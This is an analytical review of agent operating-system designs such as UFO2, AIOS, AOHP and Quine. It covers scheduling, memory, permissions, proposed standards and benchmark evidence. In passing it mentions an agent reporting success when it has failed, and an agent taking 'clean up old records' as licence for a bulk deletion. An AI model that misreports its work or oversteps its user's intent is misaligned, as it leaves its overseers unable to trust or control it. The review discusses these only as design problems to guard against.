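| Command line | A command for the job | New options or a new output format | The text that the command prints |
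| Structured screen data | Correctly labeled controls | Missing labels, custom-drawn controls | The labels and contents of listed controls |
| Rendered screen | Nothing | New layouts, unexpected pop-ups | An image of what is on display |

From top to bottom, the app's developer does less, the model has to infer more, and failures become harder to notice. When a developer withdraws a function, the call returns an error and the coordinator can react. When a developer moves a button, a click can land on the button next to it and seem to succeed. Zhang, Huang and colleagues describe this as a chronic problem with older automation scripts, which replay recorded clicks. An agent copes better because its model gets a fresh view of the screen, but it can still choose the wrong button. APIs can also fail without returning an error, for example if a budget function starts returning totals without tax.

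An app's maker can also obstruct screen control. Zhao and colleagues say AOHP needs better support for some apps, including those that draw their own controls or block automation. Some makers will have a commercial reason to resist. For example, a store that earns money from what it displays in its own app gains little from being listed beside competitors in a neutral comparison.

None of the routes gives the coordinator an application's full state. UFO2's HostAgent has the list of open applications, the screenshots and whatever the AppAgents put on the blackboard. If the Excel AppAgent writes down the wrong row, the HostAgent is unlikely to detect the error once another window covers the spreadsheet. AOHP's records of file changes and notifications help with events that don't appear on the screen. But a website can display "Submitted" and reject the supplier an hour later, and neither system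 would detect the rejection without checking again. For the supplier form, fetching the saved record from the website, through an API if it has one, and comparing it with the spreadsheet would be a better test than the Edge AppAgent's own report.

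## How would many agents share models, memory and tools?

UFO2 and AOHP deal with how an agent reaches an application, which is a separate problem from how agents share resources. If an office ran one agent per invoice, thirty agents might need the same model at once, on a graphics card with room for only a few of them. AIOS, which Mei and colleagues first posted in 2024 and later revised, is working software for managing this kind of sharing.

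### A request's path through AIOS

An AIOS agent requests the model, a tool or a file by sending a query to the AIOS kernel, which turns the query into system calls. To read an invoice, for example, an agent might need one call to storage to fetch the PDF and another to the model to find the total.

Each call gets its own thread, a strand of execution that can pause without holding up the others. Calls wait in separate queues for the model, memory, storage and tools, so an agent waiting for the model doesn't delay one that only needs a file. A scheduler takes calls from the queues and passes each to the module that handles it.

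Developers can run their existing agents on AIOS through adapters that Mei and colleagues wrote for several agent frameworks, including AutoGen and MetaGPT. The adapters redirect the agents' model requests to AIOS. *LiteCUA* (2025) describes a computer-use agent that runs on AIOS.

### Taking turns on one model

Mei and colleagues tested two scheduling rules. First-in-first-out completes requests in the order they arrive. Round robin gives each request a short slice of time and sends it to the back of the queue if it is unfinished.

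Suppose three requests arrive together and need 9, 1 and 1 units of the model's time. With one-unit slices, they finish as follows:

| Request | Length | Finish time, first-in-first-out | Finish time, round robin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 11 |
| B | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 11 | 3 |
| Mean | | 10 | 5.3 |

Round robin has the lower mean finishing time here because the long request happened to be first in line. When requests are equally long, its mean is higher than that of first-in-first-out. Three requests of 3 units each finish at 3, 6 and 9 under first-in-first-out, a mean of 6, but at 7, 8 and 9 under round robin, a mean of 8.

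Switching also takes time, and round robin switches three times in the example, from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A. If each switch takes s units, B finishes s later, C 2s later and A 3s later, which adds 2s to the mean finishing time. Round robin therefore keeps its advantage as long as a switch takes less than about 2.3 units.

Running the shortest requests first would give the lowest mean waiting time, but their lengths are unknown in advance. Steinder and Franke point out that an agent can run indefinitely if it keeps replanning without making progress. They want quotas on tokens (the words and word fragments a model processes), tool calls, time and cost.

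Round robin also has to interrupt the model partway through a request. If the model has produced some text when the time slice ends, AIOS's context manager saves that text. If the model is still processing the prompt, AIOS saves the key-value cache, which holds the intermediate results computed from the prompt so far. The request resumes from there on its next turn. Mei and colleagues compared the final outputs of two small models with and without interruptions, and the outputs got the maximum score on two measures of text similarity.

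### Did AIOS save time?

Mei and colleagues ran their main timing test on one graphics card with 24 GB of memory. They used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, set up to handle one prompt at a time. Up to 250 agents worked at the same time on short programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark.

| | Total time (minutes) | Average wait (minutes) | 90th-percentile wait (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AIOS | 152.1 | 9.8 | 11.0 |
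| AIOS, first-in-first-out | 74.2 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| AIOS, round robin | 77.3 | 3.2 | 4.2 |

Both rules cut the total time by about half. First-in-first-out had the lower average wait, while round robin had the lower 90th percentile, the time within which nine out of ten waits ended. This is plausible if most of the problems needed similar amounts of time. Time slicing would then do little to reduce the average wait, and switching between requests would add some time, but fewer requests would be stuck behind an unusually long one.

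However, the baseline was weak. Without AIOS, the agents kept trying to load prompts that didn't fit in the card's memory. Mei and colleagues attribute the speedup to avoiding those attempts, which any queue would do. First-in-first-out, about the simplest queue there is, produced the entire saving in total time, and the more elaborate rule took three minutes longer.

Limiting the model to one prompt at a time also left much of the card idle. Inference servers, the programs that run models for many users, process requests in batches. At each step, the server computes the next token for every request in the batch, then removes finished requests and admits new ones. The batch can grow until the key-value caches fill the card's memory.

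*Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced vLLM, a server that fits more caches on a graphics card. Earlier servers reserved one continuous stretch of memory for the longest answer a request might need, and only 20–38% of the cache memory held useful data. vLLM divides each cache into small blocks and stores them wherever there is space, as an operating system does with pages of memory. It handled two to four times as many requests as earlier servers at the same latency.

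The AIOS test probably had enough memory for batching. The model's 8 billion parameters take up about 16 GB at two bytes each, which leaves up to 8 GB. Kwon and colleagues report that an older 13-billion-parameter model needs 800 KB of cache per token. Even at that rate, 8 GB would hold 10,000 tokens, or ten prompts of 1,000 tokens each. In the example with three requests, an ideal batch would run all of them together and finish them at 9, 1 and 1, for a mean of 3.7. Real batches slow each request somewhat.

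Mei and colleagues compared AIOS only with the same agents running without it, so it is unclear whether its scheduler would add anything to a server like vLLM. Rutgers' licensing page, *Large Language Model Agent Operating Systems*, advertises speedups of up to two times, but a company that already batches its requests may not get that much.

AIOS also raised some benchmark scores slightly. With GPT-4o-mini as the model, ReAct agents, which alternate between reasoning and actions, went from 5.5% to 7.3% on GAIA, a set of general-assistant questions. AutoGen agents went from 7.3% to 9.7%. On SWE-Bench-Lite, a set of 300 software repair tasks, ReAct went from 3.9% to 4.3%, a gain of about one task, while AutoGen and MetaGPT stayed at 4.3% and 5.9%. Mei and colleagues credit better-structured prompts, a format check on tool calls and the prevention of tool conflicts. Developers could add the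 first two to an agent without an operating system.

### Agents that leave and come back

Batching solves only part of the problem, because an agent sends the model a new request after every tool call. *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (2026) analyzed two weeks of agent traffic on a platform with more than 10,000 graphics processors. Sessions in the sample averaged about 12 requests. Since each request usually repeats most of the previous one, a server that has kept the key-value cache needs to process only the new part.

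But the cache takes up memory on the card while the agent waits for its tool, which can take 100 seconds or more according to *TripleKV* (2026). Other agents' requests may push it out during that wait. *CacheWise* (2026) found that a server handling coding agents' requests in order of arrival repeatedly discards caches and has to rebuild them. Some newer systems keep the cache on the card throughout the tool call, and others move it to main memory. TripleKV can store it on disk and uses information about the tool call to start bringing it back before the agent needs it.

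The order of requests also affects whether a busy server keeps up. *Throughput-Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference and AI Agents* (2025) analyzed several servers mathematically and found that the basic version of vLLM could become unstable under moderate load, while another scheduler, Sarathi-Serve, could sustain the highest possible load. When agents' tasks pass through several models, a scheduler can fail even if it never leaves a processor idle while work is waiting.

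Keeping caches can be unfair, since it favors agents that already have one. Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, measure the harm to each agent by its slowdown:

slowdown = (running time while sharing + waiting time) / running time alone

In the earlier example, first-in-first-out gives A a slowdown of 1 and C a slowdown of 11. Round robin gives them 1.2 and 3. Lee and colleagues add up the delays over an agent's whole session, because a wait may be tolerable once but not fifty times. They then adjust for overall load, so that an agent doesn't count as badly treated just because the server is busy.

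The Duru system gives priority to the agents that have fallen furthest behind an equal share. In tests with three models and recorded agent workloads, it reduced the 99th percentile of adjusted slowdown by 44% on average. Its throughput was 92–127% of the best existing system's, so fairness sometimes reduced throughput. These tests are stronger evidence for scheduling whole agents instead of single requests than the AIOS test is, because the comparison included current production servers such as NVIDIA's Dynamo.

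### Shared accounts and shared machines

Many people who run agents use a model through an API, so they have no graphics card to schedule. Their bottleneck is the provider's limit on requests and tokens per minute. *HiveMind* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes starting 11 Claude Code agents on one account. Three crashed after connection errors, each having used about 45,000 tokens. Agyemang and colleagues believe all 11 would have finished if they had started five seconds apart.

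HiveMind is a program that sits between the agents and the provider. It limits how many requests are open at once, slows down when errors or delays increase, and retries failed requests without involving the agent. On a simulated provider with 10 or more agents, it cut the share of agents that failed from 72–100% to 0–18%. Retrying mattered most. With only the limit on open requests, 82% of agents still failed in a replay of the original incident. But the simulated agents stopped at the first error they couldn't recover from, so software that already retries sensibly would gain less.

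Agents can also block one another inside the program that runs them. *AgentRM* (She, 2026) collected complaints from users of six agent frameworks. In one case, background tasks in OpenClaw held up a user's message for more than six hours. AgentRM puts users' messages ahead of agents' subtasks, and both ahead of background work. It also looks for stuck tasks every five seconds and retries or ends them.

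The headline results in She's AgentRM paper are an 86% cut in 95th-percentile latency, a 168% rise in throughput and no stuck agents, compared with 29 under first-in-first-out scheduling. The paper attributes the first two to a high-load simulation, but they match a different one, in which 30% of tasks hung. In the high-load results, latency fell by about 50%, throughput rose by 68%, and 7 agents still got stuck. AgentRM also left 269 of 280 tasks with delays of more than 30 seconds, barely fewer than the 277 under first-in-first-out. All of these results come from simulations, which assume that half of the stuck tasks would succeed on a retry.

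The computer running the tools can also be a bottleneck. In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded 144 runs of a coding agent and found that 55–60% of the time went to starting the agent's environment and running its tools. A scheduler that manages only the model can't shorten that time.

Memory ran short before processor time did. An agent typically needed about 185 MB, but running a test suite could push it to several gigabytes for a second or two. In the most extreme case, the peak was 15 times the average. Reserving enough memory for the peak wastes most of it, but if only the average is reserved, Linux may kill the agent in the middle of a task.

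AgentCgroup sets a limit for each tool call and slows down low-priority agents when memory runs short. Zheng and colleagues tested it by replaying the memory use of three agents at 50 times normal speed. With too little memory for all three, ordinary Linux killed one, while AgentCgroup let all three finish. With slightly more memory, AgentCgroup cut the 95th-percentile delay in giving memory to the high-priority agent from 71 to 50 milliseconds. They have not yet tested it on live agents.

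An agent could also manage the queue itself. *AOS-Bench* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave this job to five systems, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol. In the harder test, 20 tasks arrived over an hour on a machine with four processor cores and 8 GB of memory. Every system scored 13 to 23 points lower than when it did the same tasks separately. Most of the loss came from tasks that the agents never started, didn't finish in time, or finished only after exceeding the memory limit.

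Zhu and colleagues also tested GLM-5.3 with a fixed rule of two tasks at a time. This scored 2.7 points higher than the model's own management on medium workloads and 1.6 points lower on heavy ones. When they gave the model advice on managing heavy workloads, it took on more tasks, but its score fell from 44% to 39%. Kimi K3 completed 30, 6 and 30 tasks in three attempts at the same list of 30. For now, a few lines of ordinary code seem to manage workloads about as well as a language model does, and they behave the same way every time.

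### What should stay in memory?

Agents also accumulate records of their exchanges with models and tools. AIOS's memory manager compresses these records and keeps them in main memory up to a limit. Beyond that, it moves the least recently used ones to disk and reads them back if an agent requests them.

In the code printed with the paper, the limit applies to all agents combined, but the code moves records to disk only from the agent that has just written one. An agent that has stored very little can therefore have its records moved because others have stored a lot. This causes a delay but doesn't lose data.

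Choosing what the model should see is harder. The model can't use a fact saved on disk unless that fact is also in its context window. Steinder and Franke list this as an open problem, with no principled rule for which tokens to remove. Removing the oldest tokens first is a poor rule, since an instruction that still applies, such as "never submit a payment", may be the oldest line in the record.

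AgentRM scores each message by its recency, its importance and whether it contains something like a decision or a commitment. When space runs out, it summarizes important messages and drops the least valuable ones. In simulated sessions of 400 messages, it kept 99% of the key information, compared with 65% for a method modeled on MemGPT, an earlier memory system. It also used about 34,000 tokens on summaries, compared with 17,000 for the other method. The test measures how well key messages are kept, and the scoring formula gives those messages a bonus, so real conversations, where nobody has marked the key messages, would be a harder test.

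*MemOS* (2025) proposes a single manager for three kinds of memory: text stored outside the model, key-value caches, and knowledge in the model's parameters. A longer paper from July, also called *MemOS* (2025), adds a scheduler and a store that keeps successive versions of a memory. Keeping versions could help with UFO2's blackboard, where an old budget figure stays beside its correction, but the agent would still have to ask for the right version.

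### Tools and permissions

Some tools can serve only a few agents at a time. AIOS keeps a table of the tools in use, and if the next request in the queue needs a tool that has reached its limit, AIOS skips that request and looks for another that can run. It also checks a tool's inputs before starting it, so that a badly formed request doesn't crash the tool.

AIOS assigns agents to privilege groups, which determine whose records they can read or change, and asks the user to confirm irreversible operations such as deletions. The printed code for the group check appears to contain a mistake, because it looks up the group of the agent making the request instead of the group of the agent whose data would be read or changed. Mei and colleagues report no test of these permissions.

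Limits on simultaneous use don't prevent every conflict. Suppose a budget line has $1,000 left, and two agents are handling invoices for $600 and $500. If both agents read the balance before either drafts an authorization, each finds enough money, and together they overspend by $100. AIOS could run these tool calls one at a time and still not prevent the mistake, because the second agent can read the balance after the first agent has read it but before the first has acted on it. Databases prevent this with transactions, which group the reading and the writing into a single step that other programs can't interrupt.

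The AIOS tests would not reveal such an error, because each agent or team of agents worked on a separate problem. The tasks in AOS-Bench don't depend on one another either. AIOS's ability to help agents coordinate several applications correctly is therefore untested. A test could give two agents those invoices at the same moment, repeat this many times, and count how often the authorizations exceed the budget.

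## Is a new operating system needed?

Databases have long been able to prevent the budget mistake in that example. Designers of agent systems disagree about how many other problems existing software already solves, so they variously call for a new operating system, a layer on top of an existing one, shared standards, or nothing new.

### Replacing the desktop or adding to it

Liu and colleagues call for the biggest change, a "clean-slate" redesign, because they attribute the trouble with screen control and broad permissions to a mismatch between agents and systems built for people at a screen. AgentOS would replace the desktop and applications but keep Windows or Linux underneath, so it would change what users see and what developers sell more than how the computer works.

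UFO2 and AOHP are based on the more cautious premise that existing applications are too useful to give up and agents mainly lack good ways to reach them. They are also the best argument against AgentOS, because they give agents structured data and direct functions without removing the desktop. Someone checking a draft authorization still needs to see the invoice and the budget, and a spreadsheet is a good way to view a budget.

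The strongest objection to UFO2's approach is that a layer on top of an existing operating system inherits that system's weaknesses. For example, an agent in UFO2's second desktop still has the user's identity and credentials. AOHP could do more to fix this because it modifies Android itself, an approach that falls between adding to an operating system and replacing it.

### The argument from POSIX and Kubernetes

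Steinder and Franke, who work at IBM, cite two precedents to argue that the field should agree on basic functions, and on what each one guarantees, before it settles on a platform.

Unix once existed in dozens of versions, and a program written for one might not run on another. POSIX, a standard for Unix-like systems, specified what a process is and what each system call does. A program written to the standard could then run on any system that followed it.

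Companies that ran software across many servers later faced a similar problem with incompatible tools. Kubernetes, an open-source system that starts, connects and restarts programs on groups of machines, gave them common concepts. These include the pod, a set of programs that run together, and the health check, which tests whether a program is still responding. Kubernetes runs on top of Linux and extends Linux's controls to many machines. Steinder and Franke want an agent operating system to be a third layer of the same kind.

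In their account, both histories began with experiments, then people agreed on a few concepts, and eventually the platforms all supported those concepts. They place agents in the experimental phase. An agent written for LangGraph, a popular framework, doesn't run on its competitor CrewAI. A skill written for one harness, the ordinary software that runs a model's loop and tools, doesn't transfer to another.

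Steinder and Franke also claim that reliability and safety are "infrastructure properties, not model properties". Models don't reliably find and fix their own mistakes, and an instruction in a prompt can't force an agent to stay within a budget, but software outside the model can cut the agent off. The claim is convincing for safety limits, since a payment check works the same way however good the model is, but it is too broad for reliability. If the model misreads the total on an invoice, a system with perfect permission checks will still draft the wrong payment.

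### The thirteen functions

Steinder and Franke derive their functions by taking each service of an ordinary operating system or of Kubernetes and asking what it guaranteed, whether agents need the same thing, and what would have to change. The grouping here is looser than theirs:

| Purpose | Functions | What they would do | An unsolved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running agents | Agent lifecycle, orchestration | Start, identify and stop agents, divide work, enforce budgets | Nobody knows in advance how long an agent will run |
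| Connecting them | Skills registry, tool mediation, agent-to-agent communication, AI-aware networking | Vet skills, and pass on or refuse calls and messages | A tool's description may omit side effects |
| Managing information | Context management, agent memory | Choose what the model sees and store the rest | Two agents can save contradictory notes |
| Setting limits | Identity and authorization, behavioral guardrails | Decide what each agent may do and block the rest | Rules in ordinary language have no exact test |
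| Handling failure | Failure detection, checkpoints and compensation, observability | Notice failures, recover from them, record what happened | An agent can report success when it has failed |

They rate five of the thirteen functions as open, meaning nobody has defined what those functions should guarantee. Two have early proposals, and six have prototypes but incomplete specifications. Only the agent lifecycle and identity look achievable soon by extending existing mechanisms.

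IBM has built some of the functions in rossoctl, an open-source prototype that runs on Kubernetes. It is meant for data centers and leaves out personal agents, so it provides little evidence about whether the same functions would work on a laptop.

Steinder and Franke don't claim that their list is complete or minimal, and it differs slightly between their summary table and their text. The table counts checkpoints and failure detection separately, while the text combines them and adds secure code execution. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) proposes another set of components that would keep the same meaning across implementations. Others evidently see a need for common terms too, but there are now at least two lists.

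The strongest objection to the IBM argument is that it relies on two standards that succeeded, when others failed. In the 1980s, committees specified the OSI network protocols in detail, but networks adopted TCP/IP, which was already in use. Kubernetes itself spread as working software. Agreement on concepts may therefore result from one system becoming popular. If so, a specification written now could standardize the wrong things.

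The paper also gives weak evidence that the need is urgent. It cites an industry study that found that 95% of companies' AI deployments were failing, mostly because of brittle workflows, missing context and poor integration. That study didn't test whether shared functions would have prevented any of these failures.

### Where the comparison breaks down

In *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, Lin and colleagues accept a comparison with ordinary computers only if both sides use the same mechanism, and they ask where each comparison breaks down. The comparison holds for the vLLM server because it divides its cache into pages. It holds only partly for agent memory, because Linux can move a page of memory to disk and back without changing a byte, while an agent that replaces an old conversation with a summary permanently loses some detail. The paper reports no new experiments, and its main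 use is in distinguishing what carries over from ordinary computers and what doesn't.

The most obvious difference is that a model's output varies. Steinder and Franke point out that repeating a failed run may therefore not reproduce the failure. Kubernetes' health checks don't help much either, since a program can respond promptly with a wrong answer.

But they seem mistaken when they write that predictable behavior makes memory isolation enforceable. The processor blocks a program from reading another's memory whether the program is predictable, faulty or hostile. Variation in agents' behavior makes them harder to test, budget for and debug, but ordinary code can still confine them.

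Another difference is that agents take actions in the outside world that may be impossible to undo. Steinder and Franke acknowledge that this problem is not specific to language models, because a simple script that sends emails has it too. Database researchers have worked since at least the early 1980s on compensating transactions, which offset a completed step with another one, such as a refund. Agents make the problem more serious because they choose such actions themselves, often in an order that no programmer planned.

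Permissions are the hardest of these problems for existing software. Kubernetes assigns a program its permissions when someone deploys it, which works if the developer knows what the program will need. Suppose the invoice agent finds that a supplier has moved its bills to a new web portal. A system that allows only what is on a list would stop the agent there, but allowing any website would remove the protection the list was meant to provide.

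A listed permission can also be too broad. In one of Steinder and Franke's examples, an agent reads "clean up old records" as approval for a bulk deletion. The agent may well have permission to delete records, but whether it should delete these depends on what the user meant, which the kernel has no access to. Steinder and Franke want permission checks to take account of the agent's current goal, its place in the task and the data it has already read, but there is no standard way to do this. Many current products use another language model to judge such cases, which brings the variation back into the check.

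### Agents as operating systems without protections

Li and colleagues think that people looking for an operating system to run beneath agents overlook that some agents already act as one. For security purposes, they count an agent as an operating system if it shares the computer's resources among several activities, controls access to them through tool calls, and keeps information between sessions. A chatbot meets none of these criteria, and a model that calls tools but remembers nothing meets only the second. Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, OpenHands and AutoGPT meet all three.

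A web browser arguably meets these criteria too. It shares memory and connections among tabs, restricts what web pages can reach, and keeps cookies and extensions between sessions. Browsers gained strong internal protections without requiring a replacement for Windows. The criteria are therefore more useful for identifying programs that need such protections than for defining an operating system.

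Li and colleagues' list of 116 textbook mechanisms covers 19 areas, from files to clocks. They gave each mechanism one of four verdicts:

| Verdict | Mechanisms | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | 11 | It works essentially as it does in an operating system | Reading a file |
| Degraded | 26 | The function exists, but its protection depends on the model or on an incomplete check | A prompt that tells the model to stay in one folder |
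| Missing | 65 | They found no counterpart | A memory limit for each task |
| Mutated | 14 | A counterpart exists but behaves differently | Resuming a session, which restores its text but not its full state |

They also identified nine features with no textbook counterpart, such as tokens, a computing resource that is also a bill.

The test for separating isomorphic mechanisms from degraded ones comes from James Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force. It requires a security check to cover every access, resist tampering by the program it governs, and be simple enough for someone to verify. A rule in a prompt meets none of these requirements. Seven of the 11 isomorphic mechanisms are ordinary functions. The other four are protections that operate at the boundary between the agent and the computer. Inside the agent, all six mechanisms for limiting resources were missing.

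### What can the count show?

The authors assigned the verdicts themselves. They based 84 of the 116 on their own analysis of the products' documentation and design, and the other 32 on an experiment or published evidence. Their thirteen experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI covered 25 mechanisms and changed only two verdicts, both from missing to degraded. So few changes is reassuring, but it doesn't give an error rate for the other verdicts, because the 25 mechanisms were chosen as ones the documentation couldn't settle.

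The totals also depend on how textbooks divide up the subject. Files account for 12 mechanisms and resource limits for six, so files get twice the weight. A missing debugger counts as much as a missing boundary between trusted and untrusted instructions, so the share of mechanisms missing, 56%, doesn't measure how dangerous an agent is.

The general pattern is more reliable than the exact numbers. Even if a dozen of the mechanisms labeled missing were fully present, missing ones would still outnumber isomorphic ones 53 to 23. Li and colleagues plan to publish the evidence for each label so that readers can dispute it. Having a second team label the same 116 mechanisms without seeing the first team's answers would be a better check.

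The best reply to Li and colleagues is that the computer may already have a mechanism that the agent lacks. Linux can limit an agent's memory from outside, and AgentCgroup already does so for each tool call. Li and colleagues deliberately don't count these outside limits, because limits on the whole agent don't separate the user's request from a hostile email inside it. That is a good reason for instructions but a weaker one for memory, processes and files, which a designer could protect by dividing the agent into several ordinary programs.

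### Would ordinary software and better models be enough?

*Quine* (Ke, 2026) makes every agent a separate process, so the operating system's kernel isolates, schedules and limits it like any other program. Ke classes AIOS and UFO2 as "pseudo-OS middleware" that imitates the kernel's work in its own code. Agents in such systems typically share a single process, so a crash in one can bring down the others.

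A Quine agent receives its instructions as a command-line argument and its data through a separate input channel. It delegates work by starting another copy of itself. When its context window fills up, it saves its notes and restarts with an empty window. The whole program is about 5,700 lines long.

In one trial of Quine, Ke gave an agent eight turns to search 1,000 files for the one with meaningful content. The agent started ten copies of itself, which started 25 more. In another trial, agents had to find a passage in texts of up to 279,000 tokens. Quine succeeded on all eight samples, while a version that loaded the entire text failed on five. Ke offers these results as proof that the design runs and does not claim that it outperforms other systems.

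A post from MLOps Community, a site for engineers who run machine-learning systems, similarly argues that an agent often works faster and more reliably with a plain command line and a file system than with a complex protocol.

Ke also gives the strongest reply to this position. Ordinary processes have no built-in way to undo a failed attempt while keeping what the agent learned from it. If an agent edits ten files and realizes its approach was wrong, it should restore the files but remember why the approach failed. Restoring an earlier copy of everything would erase the lesson along with the edits. Permissions are also a problem. Separate channels keep instructions and data apart only until both enter the model's context, and Ke says only that this may reduce some attacks.

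Sceptics also argue that better models will make much of this software unnecessary. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, harnesses contain assumptions about what a model can't do, and these go out of date. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as its context window filled, so Anthropic added context resets to the harness. It gives the need for those resets as an example of an assumption to question when a new model arrives, in this case Claude Opus 4.5. Steinder and Franke expect standardization to take years, and by then some of the assumptions behind a standard may be out of date.

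It matters which parts of a harness go out of date. For *The Empire, Long Divided, Must Unite*, Dai (2026) read the source code and revision history of three harnesses for coding agents. One, deepagents, began with many built-in features and has since dropped its standard instructions to the model and made its planning component optional. Another, pi, began with very few features and has added crash recovery, a detailed specification for stored sessions and a long catalogue of individual models' quirks.

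Better models, then, seem to need less advice, while longer tasks need more recovery and record-keeping. Three projects are too few to establish a rule, especially as one reuses another's code, but Anthropic's hosted service also fits the pattern. The company's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes keeping the harness, the session log and the closed environment where code runs separate from one another, so that a run can survive losing the environment.

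The surrounding software also strongly affects cost. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that it explained more of the variation in price for a given performance than the choice of model did. In some cases, a model's efficiency on a benchmark varied a hundredfold between setups. This is a good argument against simply waiting for better models. But the same setup helped some models and hindered others, which is a problem for anyone who wants a fixed standard. Neither of these results concerns safety.

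*AI Agents Need Operating Systems, Not Just Better Models* argues that developers should build fault isolation, recovery and record-keeping around the model instead of waiting for models to handle these themselves. This is hard to dispute for record-keeping, at least, because an accountant checking who approved a payment needs a log that the agent could not have altered, and a more capable model doesn't provide one.

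### Names and engineering

Much of this dispute is about names. Calling a coding agent an operating system doesn't change the code that would protect its user. Li and colleagues use the term in the opposite way from Steinder and Franke, but both groups want checks outside the model that it can't override. Only the parts of AgentOS above the kernel are new. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* notes that "harness" has no single definition either.

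The disagreement between Ke and the designers of AIOS is about engineering, and an experiment could settle much of it. Someone could run the same thirty invoice agents first as separate processes and then inside a single process, crash one agent on purpose each time, and count how many of the others finish. The test should also record memory use and startup time, since separate processes are likely to use more memory and take longer to start.

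Whether to remove the desktop is also a practical question, best answered by testing it with users. They could do a week's work with the desktop and a week's work without it, while researchers measured the time taken and the mistakes that went unnoticed.

Standards need a longer test. Developers could write an agent to a proposed specification, run it unchanged on two platforms, and check that both block the same actions and recover from the same failures. They would then have to repeat the test with the next generation of models. If the specification had to be rewritten for each generation, Steinder and Franke's proposal for standards would be premature.

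Evidence from different camps points to the need for a trustworthy log. Dai found that none of the three harnesses keeps a tamper-evident record that an outsider could check. Li and colleagues list building a trustworthy log among their two most urgent open problems, and Steinder and Franke want an audit record that agents can't modify. Developers could add such a log to Windows, Android or Linux now, without first deciding what an operating system is.

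## Do these designs complete more tasks than an ordinary agent?

AgentOS has no task results because nobody has built it. UFO2, AOHP and AIOS all run, and their developers report that they beat ordinary agents. UFO2's overall lead is hard to attribute to chance, but it came mostly from better access to applications and from instructions prepared in advance. Tasks that involved several applications contributed almost nothing to it. Similarly, in experiments from 2026, better access to software often helped a model, while adding more software to manage the model made little difference on average.

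### UFO2's tests in 2025

Zhang and colleagues tested UFO2 on the 154 tasks in Windows Agent Arena and the 49 in OSWorld-W, the Windows part of the OSWorld benchmark. Every agent could take at most 30 steps per task. After each task, a script checked whether the computer was in the right state.

| System | Model | Windows Agent Arena | OSWorld-W |
|---|---|---|---|
| UFO2, full version | o1 | 30.5% | 32.7% |
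| UFO2, full version | GPT-4o | 27.9% | 28.6% |
| UFO2, basic version | o1 | 25.3% | 16.3% |
| UFO2, basic version | GPT-4o | 23.4% | 16.3% |
| OpenAI's Operator | its own model | 20.8% | 14.3% |
| UFO, the predecessor of UFO2 | GPT-4o | 19.5% | 12.2% |

The basic version finds controls through UI Automation alone and works by clicking and typing. The full version adds image recognition, direct functions, and a store of help documents and past runs.

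These scores are out of date. *UI-Mate* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 70.4% on Windows Agent Arena, more than twice UFO2's best result. The 2025 tests can still show whether UFO2's design helped the models available then.

The usual comparison is between UFO2 with o1 and Operator, which differ in both model and system. It is fairer to compare UFO2 with its predecessor when both use GPT-4o. UFO2 solved 43 of the 154 tasks and its predecessor solved 30, while on OSWorld-W they solved 14 and 6. So the software around the model did matter, although the step limit may have contributed to UFO2's lead. If a step meant one call to the model, as it does in the team's efficiency figures, the limit favored UFO2, which can carry out several actions after a single call.

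With o1, the full version solved 16 OSWorld-W tasks and the basic version solved 8. All eight extra tasks were in Microsoft Office. The full version solved 14 of the 27 Office tasks, while the basic version and Operator each solved 6.

Zhang and colleagues prepared UFO2 for these tasks. They wrote the 12 Office functions by hand while working on the same 27 tasks (their list has only ten). They also wrote 34 help documents with precise step-by-step instructions tailored to the benchmark tasks. UFO2 could retrieve one document per task. In separate tests with o1, the functions raised the OSWorld-W total from 8 to 12 tasks, and the help documents raised it from 12 to 14.

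This kind of preparation is fair if the goal is to automate known work. A company that produces the same reports every month could also write functions and instructions for them. The basic version's results are a better guide to performance on requests that nobody has prepared for.

UFO2 had no special functions for Windows Agent Arena, and the full version's advantage over the basic one was proportionally smaller there. With o1, the full version completed 47 tasks and the basic version completed 39. On the benchmark's 43 office tasks, which use LibreOffice, UFO2 solved two and Operator solved three. Letting UFO2 learn from records of its own successful runs raised its OSWorld-W total with o1 by one task but cut its Windows Agent Arena total from 39 to 32.

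### Two tasks out of 22

An agent operating system is supposed to be most useful when a task involves several applications. OSWorld-W has 22 such tasks. Every version of UFO2 solved two of them (9.1%), and the best rivals, Operator and the original UFO, each solved one (4.5%).

Zhang and colleagues see "notable promise" in this result, but one task is too little to support a conclusion. For two successes in 22 attempts, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true success rates that fit the data reasonably well) is about 1% to 29%. It is more informative that the stronger model, the functions and the help documents raised the Office score from 6 tasks to 14 but left the cross-application score at two.

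### What did the HostAgent contribute?

UFO2 differs from the agents it was compared with in so many ways that the overall scores can't isolate the effect of its coordinator, the HostAgent. In an experiment that comes closer to isolating it, Zhang and colleagues turned off UFO2's own application agents and had the HostAgent direct Operator instead. Operator completed 26.0% of Windows Agent Arena tasks under the HostAgent and 20.8% alone, or about 40 tasks compared with 32.

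Chance could easily produce a gap of this size. The standard error measures how much a result typically varies by luck. For the difference between two success rates p₁ and p₂, each from n separate tasks, it is:

standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

For success rates of 0.260 and 0.208 on 154 tasks, this formula gives a standard error of 0.048, or 4.8 percentage points. The gap was 5.2 points, about one standard error. If the HostAgent made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would still appear more than a quarter of the time. By the same formula, the full UFO2 with o1 leads Operator by about two standard errors on each benchmark, which is much harder to explain by luck.

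The formula treats the two runs as if they used different tasks, but they used the same ones, so a task-by-task comparison would be more precise. The HostAgent might have completed eight tasks that the other run failed and failed none that the other run completed, which would be strong evidence in its favor. Or it might have gained 20 tasks and lost 12, which would be weak evidence. Zhang and colleagues report only the totals.

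Other things also changed when the HostAgent was added. Operator saw only one window, and it received extra tips with each subtask. Zhang and colleagues credit both changes for part of the improvement, and a developer could make either one without a coordinator.

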